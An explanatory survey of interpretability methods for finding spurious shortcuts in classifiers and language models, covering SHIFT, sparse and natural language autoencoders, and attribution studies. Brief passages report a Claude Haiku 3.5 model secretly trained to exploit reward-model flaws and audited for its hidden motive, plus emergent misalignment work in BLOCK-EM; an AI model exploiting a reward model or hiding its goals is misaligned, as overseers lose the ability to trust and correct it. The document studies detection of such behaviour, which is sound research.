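The penalties used on skin-lesion classifiers only work once somebody has marked the cue in the training data. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) proposed a repair in which a person instead inspects the internal features a classifier relies on and switches off those unrelated to its task. The researchers called this SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) and tested it on a classifier that reads short biographies and predicts whether each person is a professor or a nurse.

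The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a public dataset that labels each one with a profession and a gender. The researchers deliberately made gender a cue for profession by training only on biographies of male professors and female nurses. They tested on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

Gender perfectly predicts the occupation labels in the training data, so this is worst-case confounding, as in the early COVID-19 datasets. Methods that rely on group labels need at least a few examples that break the correlation, such as the 56 images of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset, but this training set has none.

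The classifier is built on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The researchers ran each biography through the model, averaged the activations from its second-to-last layer over all the words, and trained a linear classifier on the averages. They kept the language model's weights fixed.

### Splitting an activation into features

Single units in a language model, often called neurons, rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions that do. It rewrites an activation x as

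x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a feature's direction, with length 1, and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is, which is zero for most features on any given word. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε(x) is the error, the part of the activation that the features fail to rebuild. To get the feature activations, the autoencoder subtracts b from x, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights, adds another constant and replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises

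‖ε(x)‖ + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, with λ set to 0.1, penalizes activity, so the autoencoder learns to represent each input with few active features.

For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the autoencoder has learned three directions: "female pronouns" at (0.6, 0.8), "nursing" at (1, 0) and "academia" at (0, 1). If b is zero, the autoencoder could represent the activation (5, 4.1) exactly as 5 of "nursing" plus 4.1 of "academia", with an activity penalty of 0.1 × 9.1 = 0.91. It could also use 5 of "female pronouns" plus 2 of "nursing", which add up to (5, 4). The error would then be 0.1 and the penalty 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, for a lower total of 0.8. Switching off "female pronouns" in this second representation would change the activation from (5, 4.1) to (2, 0.1).

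Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders for the model's word embeddings (its initial representation of each word) and for several kinds of activation in every layer. They used about 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text and gave each autoencoder 64 times as many features as its input had numbers. The autoencoders failed to reproduce 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, so inspecting their features could miss a cue.

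Explanations that use features are also shorter than those that use neurons. On a grammar task, about 100 features and error terms explained most of Pythia's performance, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. In the 2025 conference version of their paper, Marks and colleagues report corresponding counts of about 500 and 50,000 for a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. The comparison somewhat overstates the features' advantage, because each error term holds much more information than one neuron.

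### Estimating what each feature does

The next step is to find the features that matter to the classifier. The effect of a feature with activation a on input x is

IE = m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x)

Here m measures the output, such as the classifier's error on the correct label, and do(a = 0) means rerunning the model with the feature set to zero. A positive effect means the classifier does worse without the feature.

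Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimate the effects from gradients:

IE ≈ (0 − a) × (1/N) Σ_α ∂m/∂a, measured at αa

The sum covers N = 10 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 0.9, so the method turns the feature down in steps, measures the gradient at each step and averages the results.

A single gradient at the feature's real value would take less compute but can be inaccurate. Suppose the log-odds of the right answer equal one feature's activation, which is 4. Removing the feature raises the error from 0.02 to 0.69, so the true effect is 0.67. The classifier is so confident at 4 that the error curve is almost flat there, and the single-gradient estimate is only 0.07. The ten-step estimate is 0.77. Marks and colleagues found that single gradients were accurate for most of Pythia but underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so they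 used the ten-step version.

Because the effect is defined by removal, these estimates come close to being a confirmation test.

### Judging 67 features

The search produced 67 features. A sparse autoencoder does not label its features, so to interpret each one, the researchers looked at the passages of general text that activated it most and the words whose predicted probability changed most when they switched it off.

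Many features responded to gendered pronouns or names. One activated on female-related words in women's biographies and made the model more likely to predict "husband" and "née". Another responded to "RN" and "nurse", so the researchers kept it. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession and set them to zero.

They had planned to do the same with neurons but gave up because they couldn't interpret them. In a separate survey, machine-learning researchers rated the features most important to this classifier at 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for the most important neurons. People outside the field might find the features harder to interpret.

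An optional last step is to retrain the linear classifier on the same biased biographies with the 55 features still turned off. This can help because the classifier must then rely on the remaining evidence, most of which concerns the profession.

### What the removal gained

The table shows percentage accuracy on the balanced set. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "nurse" as female. It should be near 50, because gender and profession are unrelated in this set. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, which is possible because the four groups are the same size.

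| Version | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Male professors, female nurses | Female professors, male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 55 features removed by hand | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| Same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 93.4 | 73.2 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 98.7 | 52.3 |
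| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 92.8 | 84.2 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

After retraining, the repaired classifier was as accurate overall as one trained on balanced data, though its accuracy on the worst group was still 3 points lower. The repair raised overall accuracy by 31 points, far more than any repair did on skin lesions, but gender had perfectly predicted occupation in the original classifier's training data, and half of the test biographies contradicted that pattern.

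Removing the features lowered accuracy on biographies of male professors and female nurses, the groups in the training data, from 99.3% to 92.5%. Retraining recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. A developer who had only biographies like these to test on would therefore see the classifier get worse.

Concept bottleneck probing, the main alternative, describes each biography only by its similarity to 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trains a classifier on those similarities. It doesn't need balanced data either, but someone must list the relevant concepts in advance. The two versions that used balanced data removed whatever contributed most to predicting gender. Choosing what to remove by human judgement matched the better of these in overall accuracy and was 13 points more accurate on the worst group.

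### What it adds to need no balanced data

The biased biographies can't show which of the two signals, gender or occupation, the classifier should learn. In SHIFT, a person supplies that information, knowing that "she" isn't evidence of nursing. If this worked on X-rays, a hospital could repair a model without first collecting images of sick and healthy patients from the same place.

The experiment only partly supports the claim by Marks and colleagues that SHIFT can remove unintended signals "even without knowing what those signals are in advance", because the people who judged the features had planted the signal themselves. A stricter test would use judges who knew only the task. The researchers also needed the balanced set to check that the repair had worked, and a developer without such data would have to trust the judgements.

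A follow-up, *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), reports a 1.7% gain in profession accuracy from autoencoders specialised for rare concepts. But its researchers chose the features automatically, by how much they helped to predict gender on the balanced set, so the method lost the advantage of working without balanced data.

### Deleting the words instead

The strongest criticism appears in *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. It argues that the task is too easy to test the method because most of the gender cue lies in a handful of words. Ten of the 55 removed features belonged to the word embeddings. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group, close to the results for all 55, while removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

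The post's author then tried a repair that needs no autoencoder, deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies and training a new classifier. Its accuracy was 93.7% overall and 89.2% in the worst group, slightly better than SHIFT with retraining. That classifier used activations from an early layer. With the layer Marks and colleagues used, word deletion reached only 86.5%, and a developer without balanced data could not easily have told which layer was better. Still, a developer who knew about the gender cue would surely try deleting the words first.

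A commenter on the post agrees with its main point, that simply deleting words can match SHIFT on this task. The commenter worries that SHIFT may have worked only because it amounted to word deletion, in which case it would fail wherever word deletion fails. They see "very weak evidence" that SHIFT works more generally, and call for a comparison on other tasks. They also argue that SHIFT has the advantage of exposing cues nobody has noticed, whereas word deletion requires knowing the cue.

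That defence is right in principle, but a much simpler method, LIME, would probably have exposed this cue too. It would very likely have picked out "she", just as it picked out "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier. SHIFT would be more valuable for cues that no list of words captures, such as tone. The biographies can't test that advantage, but researchers still use them. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares its method with SHIFT on the same biographies of professors and nurses.

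Another commenter objects that data reflecting real differences isn't biased, and that removing such facts from models will make them less predictable. SHIFT partly avoids this problem because it leaves the language model's weights unchanged and switches features off only for one classifier. Shan and Mueller (2025) tested the concern in Gemma-2-9B in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*. Removing selected features reduced stereotypes linking professions to race and gender without making the model worse at recognising the demographics of names.

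### Removing concepts during training

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) moved the removal into training by taking out chosen concept directions while a language model is being fine-tuned, so that it can't learn to rely on them. The Alignment Forum post lists this among the follow-ups with promising results on more complex data, but describes the settings as still "fairly toy".

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, which can then learn to produce the same behaviour in another way. SHIFT largely avoids this risk because it retrains only a linear classifier. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) gives evidence of the risk from a related problem, emergent misalignment, where a model fine-tuned on a narrow task also starts to behave badly elsewhere. *BLOCK-EM* picked a small set of features that controlled the bad behaviour and discouraged the model from strengthening them. This cut the behaviour by up to 95% across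 six kinds of training data without making the model worse at its task, but the behaviour returned under prolonged fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers. If a spurious cue perfectly predicted the labels, fine-tuning would constantly push a model to recover the cue in the same way.

### An automated test of cue removal

Reading dozens of features by hand is too slow for comparing hundreds of autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) therefore automated SHIFT, and Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, made the result one of eight standard tests. The test trains a second classifier to predict gender, finds the features that contribute most to its answers, and removes them from the biased profession classifier. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

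S = (A_removed − A_biased) / (A_balanced − A_biased)

The A terms are accuracies on balanced data for the classifier after the removal, the classifier before it, and a classifier trained on the intended label. The hand-picked removal in Pythia scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

Typical scores seem to be much lower than the 0.86 in the Pythia result. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured averages of 0.17 with 10 features removed and 0.35 with 500, using a standard autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. These scores aren't directly comparable with 0.86 because the test uses one layer at a time and covers four pairs of professions, plus four pairs of product categories in which the cue is whether a review is positive.

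Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 autoencoders. In most designs, autoencoders with more features removed cues less well, possibly because a concept such as gender splits into many narrow features and removing a fixed number misses some of them. The exception was the Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together. It had the best scores on Gemma-2-2B, but its advantage didn't appear on the smaller Pythia-160M.

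Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, later concluded that nobody should use the test to evaluate autoencoders. With 500 features removed, scores fell during training, as if untrained autoencoders were better. With 10 removed, they fell for two of the four autoencoders. On artificial data where the true features are known, better autoencoders scored lower when many features were removed. Scores also varied so much at random that, with 500 features removed, two single scores must differ by about 0.09 for the difference to be meaningful. These results undermine rankings of autoencoders based on the test, but they don't show that removing features fails.

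### Comparison with simple probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether features help with a more basic task, detecting a property from a model's activations. They collected 113 datasets for tasks such as recognising ungrammatical sentences or front-page headlines. For each dataset, they trained ordinary probes on Gemma-2-9B's activations and others on only the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes.

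They then imagined a developer who tries every method and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Adding the feature-based probes to the options slightly lowered average performance on test data. Adding them made no meaningful difference when training examples were few or the classes were unbalanced. With wrong labels, the feature-based probes again did no better than an ordinary probe.

Ordinary probes can also look weaker than they are. When each probe used only the last token of a text, feature-based probes won on 2.2% of the datasets. That share rose to 19.6% when only the feature-based probes could use every token, then fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could too.

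Feature-based probes also tended to do worse on new kinds of data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase. A person reading the feature's English examples would have labelled it "mentions of living rooms" with no reason to doubt it.

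A repair like SHIFT may remove a "gender" feature that covers only some of the ways a text can reveal gender. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise the related concern that if an autoencoder learns from text in which gender and profession are correlated, a feature that links them may behave differently when they no longer are. Marks and colleagues partly avoided this problem by training their autoencoders on general text, and the balanced test shows that their repair still worked when gender and profession were uncorrelated. They didn't test biographies in another language or style.

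Kantamneni and colleagues also tried something close to an automated SHIFT. For three probes that did badly on new data, each built on eight features, they had a language model rank the features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on new data by 0.024 for one probe and 0.052 for another. The third apparently needed all eight. The AUC had dropped by much more than this on the new data, so spurious features weren't the main problem.

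Their negative results don't directly contradict the biography experiment. A probe can do well by combining thousands of numbers that nobody understands, whereas SHIFT needs units that a person can recognise and remove. The researchers say they can't rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

They also found a cue that nobody had planted in a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's. A single feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In the dataset, ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers reached the same conclusion with an ordinary probe by running it over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at where it responded most. Features were more convenient because a public website had examples and descriptions for each one. Features can also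 separate several cues that an ordinary probe would blend into a single direction.

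## Unrequested language switching in Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language when the prompt was entirely in English. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, traced this to a mistake in the training data with the help of a tool that describes a model's activations in English sentences. Sparse autoencoder features, by contrast, have no labels, so somebody has to work out what they represent. The researchers used the tool to test the model before its release in February 2026, and published it that May in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026).

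Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on testing the model, mentions that outside customers who tried early versions occasionally had trouble with unexpected language switching. The problem was therefore noticeable without inspecting the model's internals.

### Turning an activation into text

A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a few short passages describing it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both of them to minimise the reconstruction error:

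L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the activation at one token, z is the verbalizer's text, and AR(z) is the activation that the reconstructor builds from it. The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers. To make the error easier to interpret, the researchers convert it into the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

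A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstructor does no better than if it always predicted the average activation, h̄.

For example, suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which is a squared distance of 0.5 from each. If the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.2) for the first and (0.4, 0.6) for the second, the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.32. Their average is 0.2, so the score is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. Anthropic's tools for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

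The loss does not require the verbalizer's text to be true or even readable, so the researchers began by having Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of each. They first trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on these guesses, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, with a penalty that kept its writing from drifting too far. In early experiments without the first stage, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text even as their scores rose.

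### From a Russian reply to the training data

In the researchers' main example, a person writes in English at three in the morning. They are drinking vodka while their mother sleeps in the next room, and they feel like dying. An early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian, which could be useless to someone who needed help.

The tool's descriptions mentioned Russian before the model had reached the word "vodka", the most obvious possible cause of the switch. At "next", the tool described the text as one that "opens with Russian". At "sitting", it described the message as broken English, "likely translated from Russian". A sparse autoencoder feature for Russia also became active at "next". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

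They then applied the tool to every token of five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and searched the descriptions for the names of languages. In all five, the language of the eventual reply appeared persistently in the descriptions long before the model wrote in it. Other foreign languages hardly appeared, so the tool wasn't just mentioning languages at random.

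The model seemed to have settled on a guess about the user's native language, often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that it had learned this from faulty examples used in *fine-tuning*, where each prompt is paired with the answer the model should give. If the prompts had been translated into English but the answers left in the original language, a model could predict the language of each answer only by working out which language the prompt came from. They later found training data like this.

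On this account, the spurious cue is whatever trace a foreign language leaves in an English sentence. These examples had the wrong answers, whereas the horse photographs with the copyright tag had correct labels. Held-out examples from the same source would probably have contained the same mistake, so a test on them would have counted answers in Russian as correct.

### A geometry problem with the wrong answer

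An appendix to the paper describes a second odd behaviour that the researchers traced to training data. During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out one answer and then gave another, which Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In one geometry problem, it repeatedly calculated an area of 24 cm² but kept writing 48, at one point blaming a demon for the error.

In this case, the researchers suspected before the inspection that the model had memorised wrong answers from mislabelled problems. The tool's description of a token in the problem statement supported this, as it included "the standard answer is 48". An attribution graph, which estimates how a model's internal features influence one another and the output, also supported it. The graph traced the answer to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was still reading the problem. The label used in training was wrong, and the model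 had received a higher reward for answering 48.

Inspection helped explain how the bad label produced such strange behaviour, but checking the label would have been enough to find the fault. That behaviour had been one of the most common concerns in an automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts. The system card's list of concerns from that review doesn't include language switching.

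### Invented details

The tool's main weakness is that its descriptions contain claims that the text doesn't support. Its description of a rhyme about a carrot quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that wasn't in the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites figures from Anthropic's paper showing that the text supported 64% of the Opus 4.6 tool's claims about themes, 28% of those about particular people or things, and 24% of those about details. The description at "next" also included a false claim that the message opened with Russian, when every word was English. Only the general theme of that description was useful.

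Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have several ways of guarding against this:

- They read the descriptions for themes rather than specific claims.
- They give more weight to a claim that recurs at several tokens, because they found that recurring claims are more often true.
- They check claims about the prompt against the prompt itself.
- They look for support from a different method before relying on a finding.

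They also tested whether the reconstructor could pick out false claims. On average, deleting a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to judge individual claims. All these tests used claims about the input text. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check because there is no text to compare them with.

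A description can be false and still get a good reconstruction score. The Alignment Forum post describes an experiment on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which the first training stage used deliberately false descriptions. The resulting tool scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one trained normally. A Claude model judged only 0.7% of the first tool's claims plausible and 7.6% of the normal tool's, so both were far less reliable than Anthropic's. One likely reason the first tool still scored well is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the latest word correctly, and the passage about that word matters most for reconstruction. A tool trained to write only that passage scored 0.67.

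Šekrst and Geld (2026) also argue, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that a description can in principle contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. They compare the reconstruction score to Clever Hans's correct answers, which didn't reveal how the horse arrived at them.

Later work has reduced the problem. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final training phase that rewards true claims and penalises false ones, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they applied the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed the training goal so that a description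 has to account for a range of possible activations. They report that this slows the growth of invented claims without making the descriptions less useful.

The language-switching case is fairly robust to this weakness because it relies on one broad theme that recurred across many tokens in five transcripts. The faulty examples also turned up where one would expect from that theme.

### Did the faulty data cause the switching?

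There is strong evidence that the faulty examples existed, but weaker evidence that they caused the behaviour. Anthropic's announcement of the tool, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), credits the tool with helping to find the training data "that caused this", but the paper describes the data only as corroborating the hypothesis.

The champagne test ruled out a single word as the necessary cue. Rewriting the message in idiomatic English would have been a stronger test. If the model was responding to traces of translation, it should then have answered in English.

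The model had also switched languages in all five transcripts. The researchers don't report what the tool found when the model answered foreign-sounding English in English. A model might often guess a user's native language without acting on it, in which case the guess alone wouldn't explain the switch.

The same paper contains a method that could have tested this. In the rhyme about the carrot, the model planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers edited the tool's description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time. They report no similar experiment changing "Russian" to "English".

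The most informative test would have been to correct the examples, retrain the model and count the language switches. The retraining would also have repaired the fault. Neither the system card nor the paper reports whether Anthropic corrected the data or how often the model switched languages before or after any correction. The system card attributes the behaviour to "earlier versions" of the model and doesn't mention that the training data caused it.

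Anthropic may well have fixed such an obvious mistake once it was found, but less language switching in the released model wouldn't show that a repair was responsible. The system card describes another early problem, in which the model hallucinated instructions from a fictional company, that became much rarer by the final version without any fix aimed at it.

### Would a search of the training data have found the fault?

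A direct search of the training data would probably have worked. If a model answers English prompts in Russian, an obvious step is to look for training examples with the same mismatch. A simple program can identify the language of each prompt and answer and list the mismatches. Somebody would then have to set aside legitimate examples, such as translation requests, but the search would not require access to the model's internals.

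It would also take little compute. By comparison, the natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so using it on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training one for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors for the reinforcement-learning stage alone.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide some evidence about when searching the training data is enough. They had AI agents investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in a *reward model*, a system that scores answers during training. Its pretraining data included documents about a fake research paper that listed the flaws. Agents that could search only the pretraining data often found these documents almost immediately, and the tool gave them no advantage. Agents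 that could search all the training data mostly looked in the wrong place, the fine-tuning data, and the tool helped them. According to Anthropic, agents with no training data to search identified the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it.

Language switching resembles the easy version of this task, because the behaviour suggests what to search for and the fault was in the fine-tuning data, where the agents tended to look first. The tool would be more valuable when it is not clear from the behaviour what to search for.

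Reading the prompts closely might also have suggested the hypothesis. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether models could identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. The small model Qwen3-8B usually did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the essays. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the essays alone. A strong model might therefore have guessed that the vodka message came from a Russian speaker, though this wouldn't have shown that Opus 4.6 had made the same guess before it replied.

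Editing prompts is another alternative. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that makes different edits to a prompt and measures how often an odd behaviour persists. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers. After the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

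In a further test, natural language autoencoders and two other inspection tools did not help an AI agent predict the effect of such edits any better than reading the transcript alone. The autoencoders' descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

This method looks for causes in the prompt, not in the training data. It might have identified the phrases that triggered the switch to Russian, but somebody would still have had to recognise them as signs of translation. The autoencoder made that step easier by describing the message as a likely translation from Russian.

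## How often inspection finds a shortcut nobody suspected

Inspection exposed the copyright tag and the blue borders on aeroplane photographs as shortcuts before anyone suspected them. The language switching in Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, was visible from outside the model. We can't tell from these cases how often inspection finds an unsuspected shortcut, because people rarely publish papers about inspecting a model and finding nothing.

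### Why success stories can't give a rate

The number of published discoveries doesn't show how often inspection succeeds, because ten discoveries could come from ten teams or from a thousand. A team that finds nothing also can't tell whether its model has no shortcuts or its method missed them. Even after a systematic search by Neuhaus and colleagues found harmful features in 233 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, nobody knows how many of the other 767 have them too.

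Many of the best-known cases, including the COVID-19 detectors and the sugar-beet network, also began with a suspicion. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) observe that, across the field, explanations have mostly succeeded with cues that researchers already knew or suspected, and seem to work less well with unexpected ones.

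To measure a detection rate, researchers need models with known shortcuts, as well as models without shortcuts to count false alarms. They usually plant a cue, confirm that the model uses it, and then test whether a method exposes it. But a planted cue may be easier or harder to find than a natural one.

### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In an earlier experiment of this kind, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted every bird in a dataset onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small network to tell the birds from the dogs. The network sorted pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds.

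The researchers made maps with 15 attribution methods and scored how similar each was to two versions of the correct diagnosis, with 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against the simpler version, which gave all the importance to the background, and the other two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against the second version, but that one was easier to match because it weighted the background by an attribution map of the same background without an animal.

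The maps were less useful to people. The researchers asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with a model's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend selling the model. With two of the three attribution methods, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With the third, the median was 3 for both models.

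Most participants noticed that the faulty model's maps highlighted unexpected parts of the picture, but some recommended the model anyway. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. A model that relies on a shortcut doesn't make such visible errors on ordinary test images.

### When nobody says what to look for

The 2022 study tested the harder situation, in which the person inspecting the model doesn't know the cue. Adebayo and colleagues used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted three cues: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each cue appeared with only one class. To confirm that a model had learned a cue, they calculated

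S = P(model answers class j with the cue added | it did not answer j without the cue)

Here j is the class that the cue appeared with in training. The researchers called a model faulty if S was above 0.85, and sound if S was below 0.1 for every cue and every class. In effect, the calculation repeats the test of pasting the copyright tag onto a car, but over many images.

They then made attribution maps of images that carried the tag. The table shows how similar these maps were, on average, to an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

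| Attribution method | Hands: faulty | Hands: sound | Knees: faulty | Knees: sound | Dogs: faulty | Dogs: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly in sound models as in faulty ones. With plain gradients on dogs, the sound models' maps came closer to the ideal than the faulty models' maps did. Clark and colleagues later found the same problem with logos on cats and dogs. For the blurred background, the faulty models' maps scored only 0.13 to 0.35, so they would have been little help even to someone who knew about the blur.

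A developer who doesn't know about the cue might inspect only images without it. The researchers therefore compared faulty and sound models' maps of such images, and concluded that the maps wouldn't alert anyone to the tag. Their figures only partly support this. With three of the four methods, the similarity between the two sets of maps was 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or little better by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But a developer with only one model has no sound model to compare it with, and wouldn't know that a shortcut had caused the difference.

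Two other kinds of explanation also helped only when the researchers already suspected the shortcut. TCAV uses concept directions to score how much a class depends on a user-supplied concept. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur, and it raised no false alarms about sound models. When they tested only legitimate concepts, such as the joints of the hand, faulty and sound models looked alike. *Influence functions* rank training images by how much they affected a prediction. Tagged training images ranked higher only when someone chose a tagged test image.

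One method generates concepts automatically by cutting images into segments and treating each one as a possible concept, but it didn't solve the problem. The segments isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples, and the method didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

### Two hundred people judge a faulty model

Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They told only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Participants rated a dog-breed classifier on the same scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the median ratings.

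| Shown to participants | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among participants who knew nothing about the cues, every kind of explanation lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant drop. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, these participants had become unsure of the model but had not rejected it. The influential training images lowered the sound model's rating just as much. Only participants who both knew about the cues and saw concept scores rejected the faulty model.

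The paper's conclusion that the explanations were ineffective for unknown cues fairly describes these decisions. The ratings don't give a detection rate, though, because a person could lower their rating without having identified the cue. A quarter of the participants also had no familiarity with machine learning. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, another 2022 paper, proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown cues and argues that some of them may be effective.

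### Laughter behind the applause

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes report a detection rate in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (September 2026). They trained classifiers to recognise five sounds: applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. For each sound, they built two datasets from real recordings, one in which the target sound always came with a second sound, such as laughter with applause, and one without the second sound.

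To find which classifiers had learned a shortcut, the researchers first tested whether recall fell when the second sound was absent. Recall is the share of examples a classifier recognises, averaged here over target and non-target clips.

| Target and second sound | Recall with second sound | Recall without it | What the method reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
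| Car and male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Bird and wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog and clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | No mention of a clock |

The dog classifier hadn't learned to use the clock, so it served as a control. The drop was significant in the other four cases.

The method uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. It silences short stretches of a recording, measures how the output changes, and keeps the 10% of the recording that affects the output most. Six audio-language models describe the audio that is left. A language model then condenses the descriptions of 30 recordings into five concepts, and a concept is kept if at least three of the six audio-language models support it.

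This identified three of the four learned shortcuts clearly and the wind only vaguely. One of the six audio models identified the wind, but too few of the others did. Three successes in four cases are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

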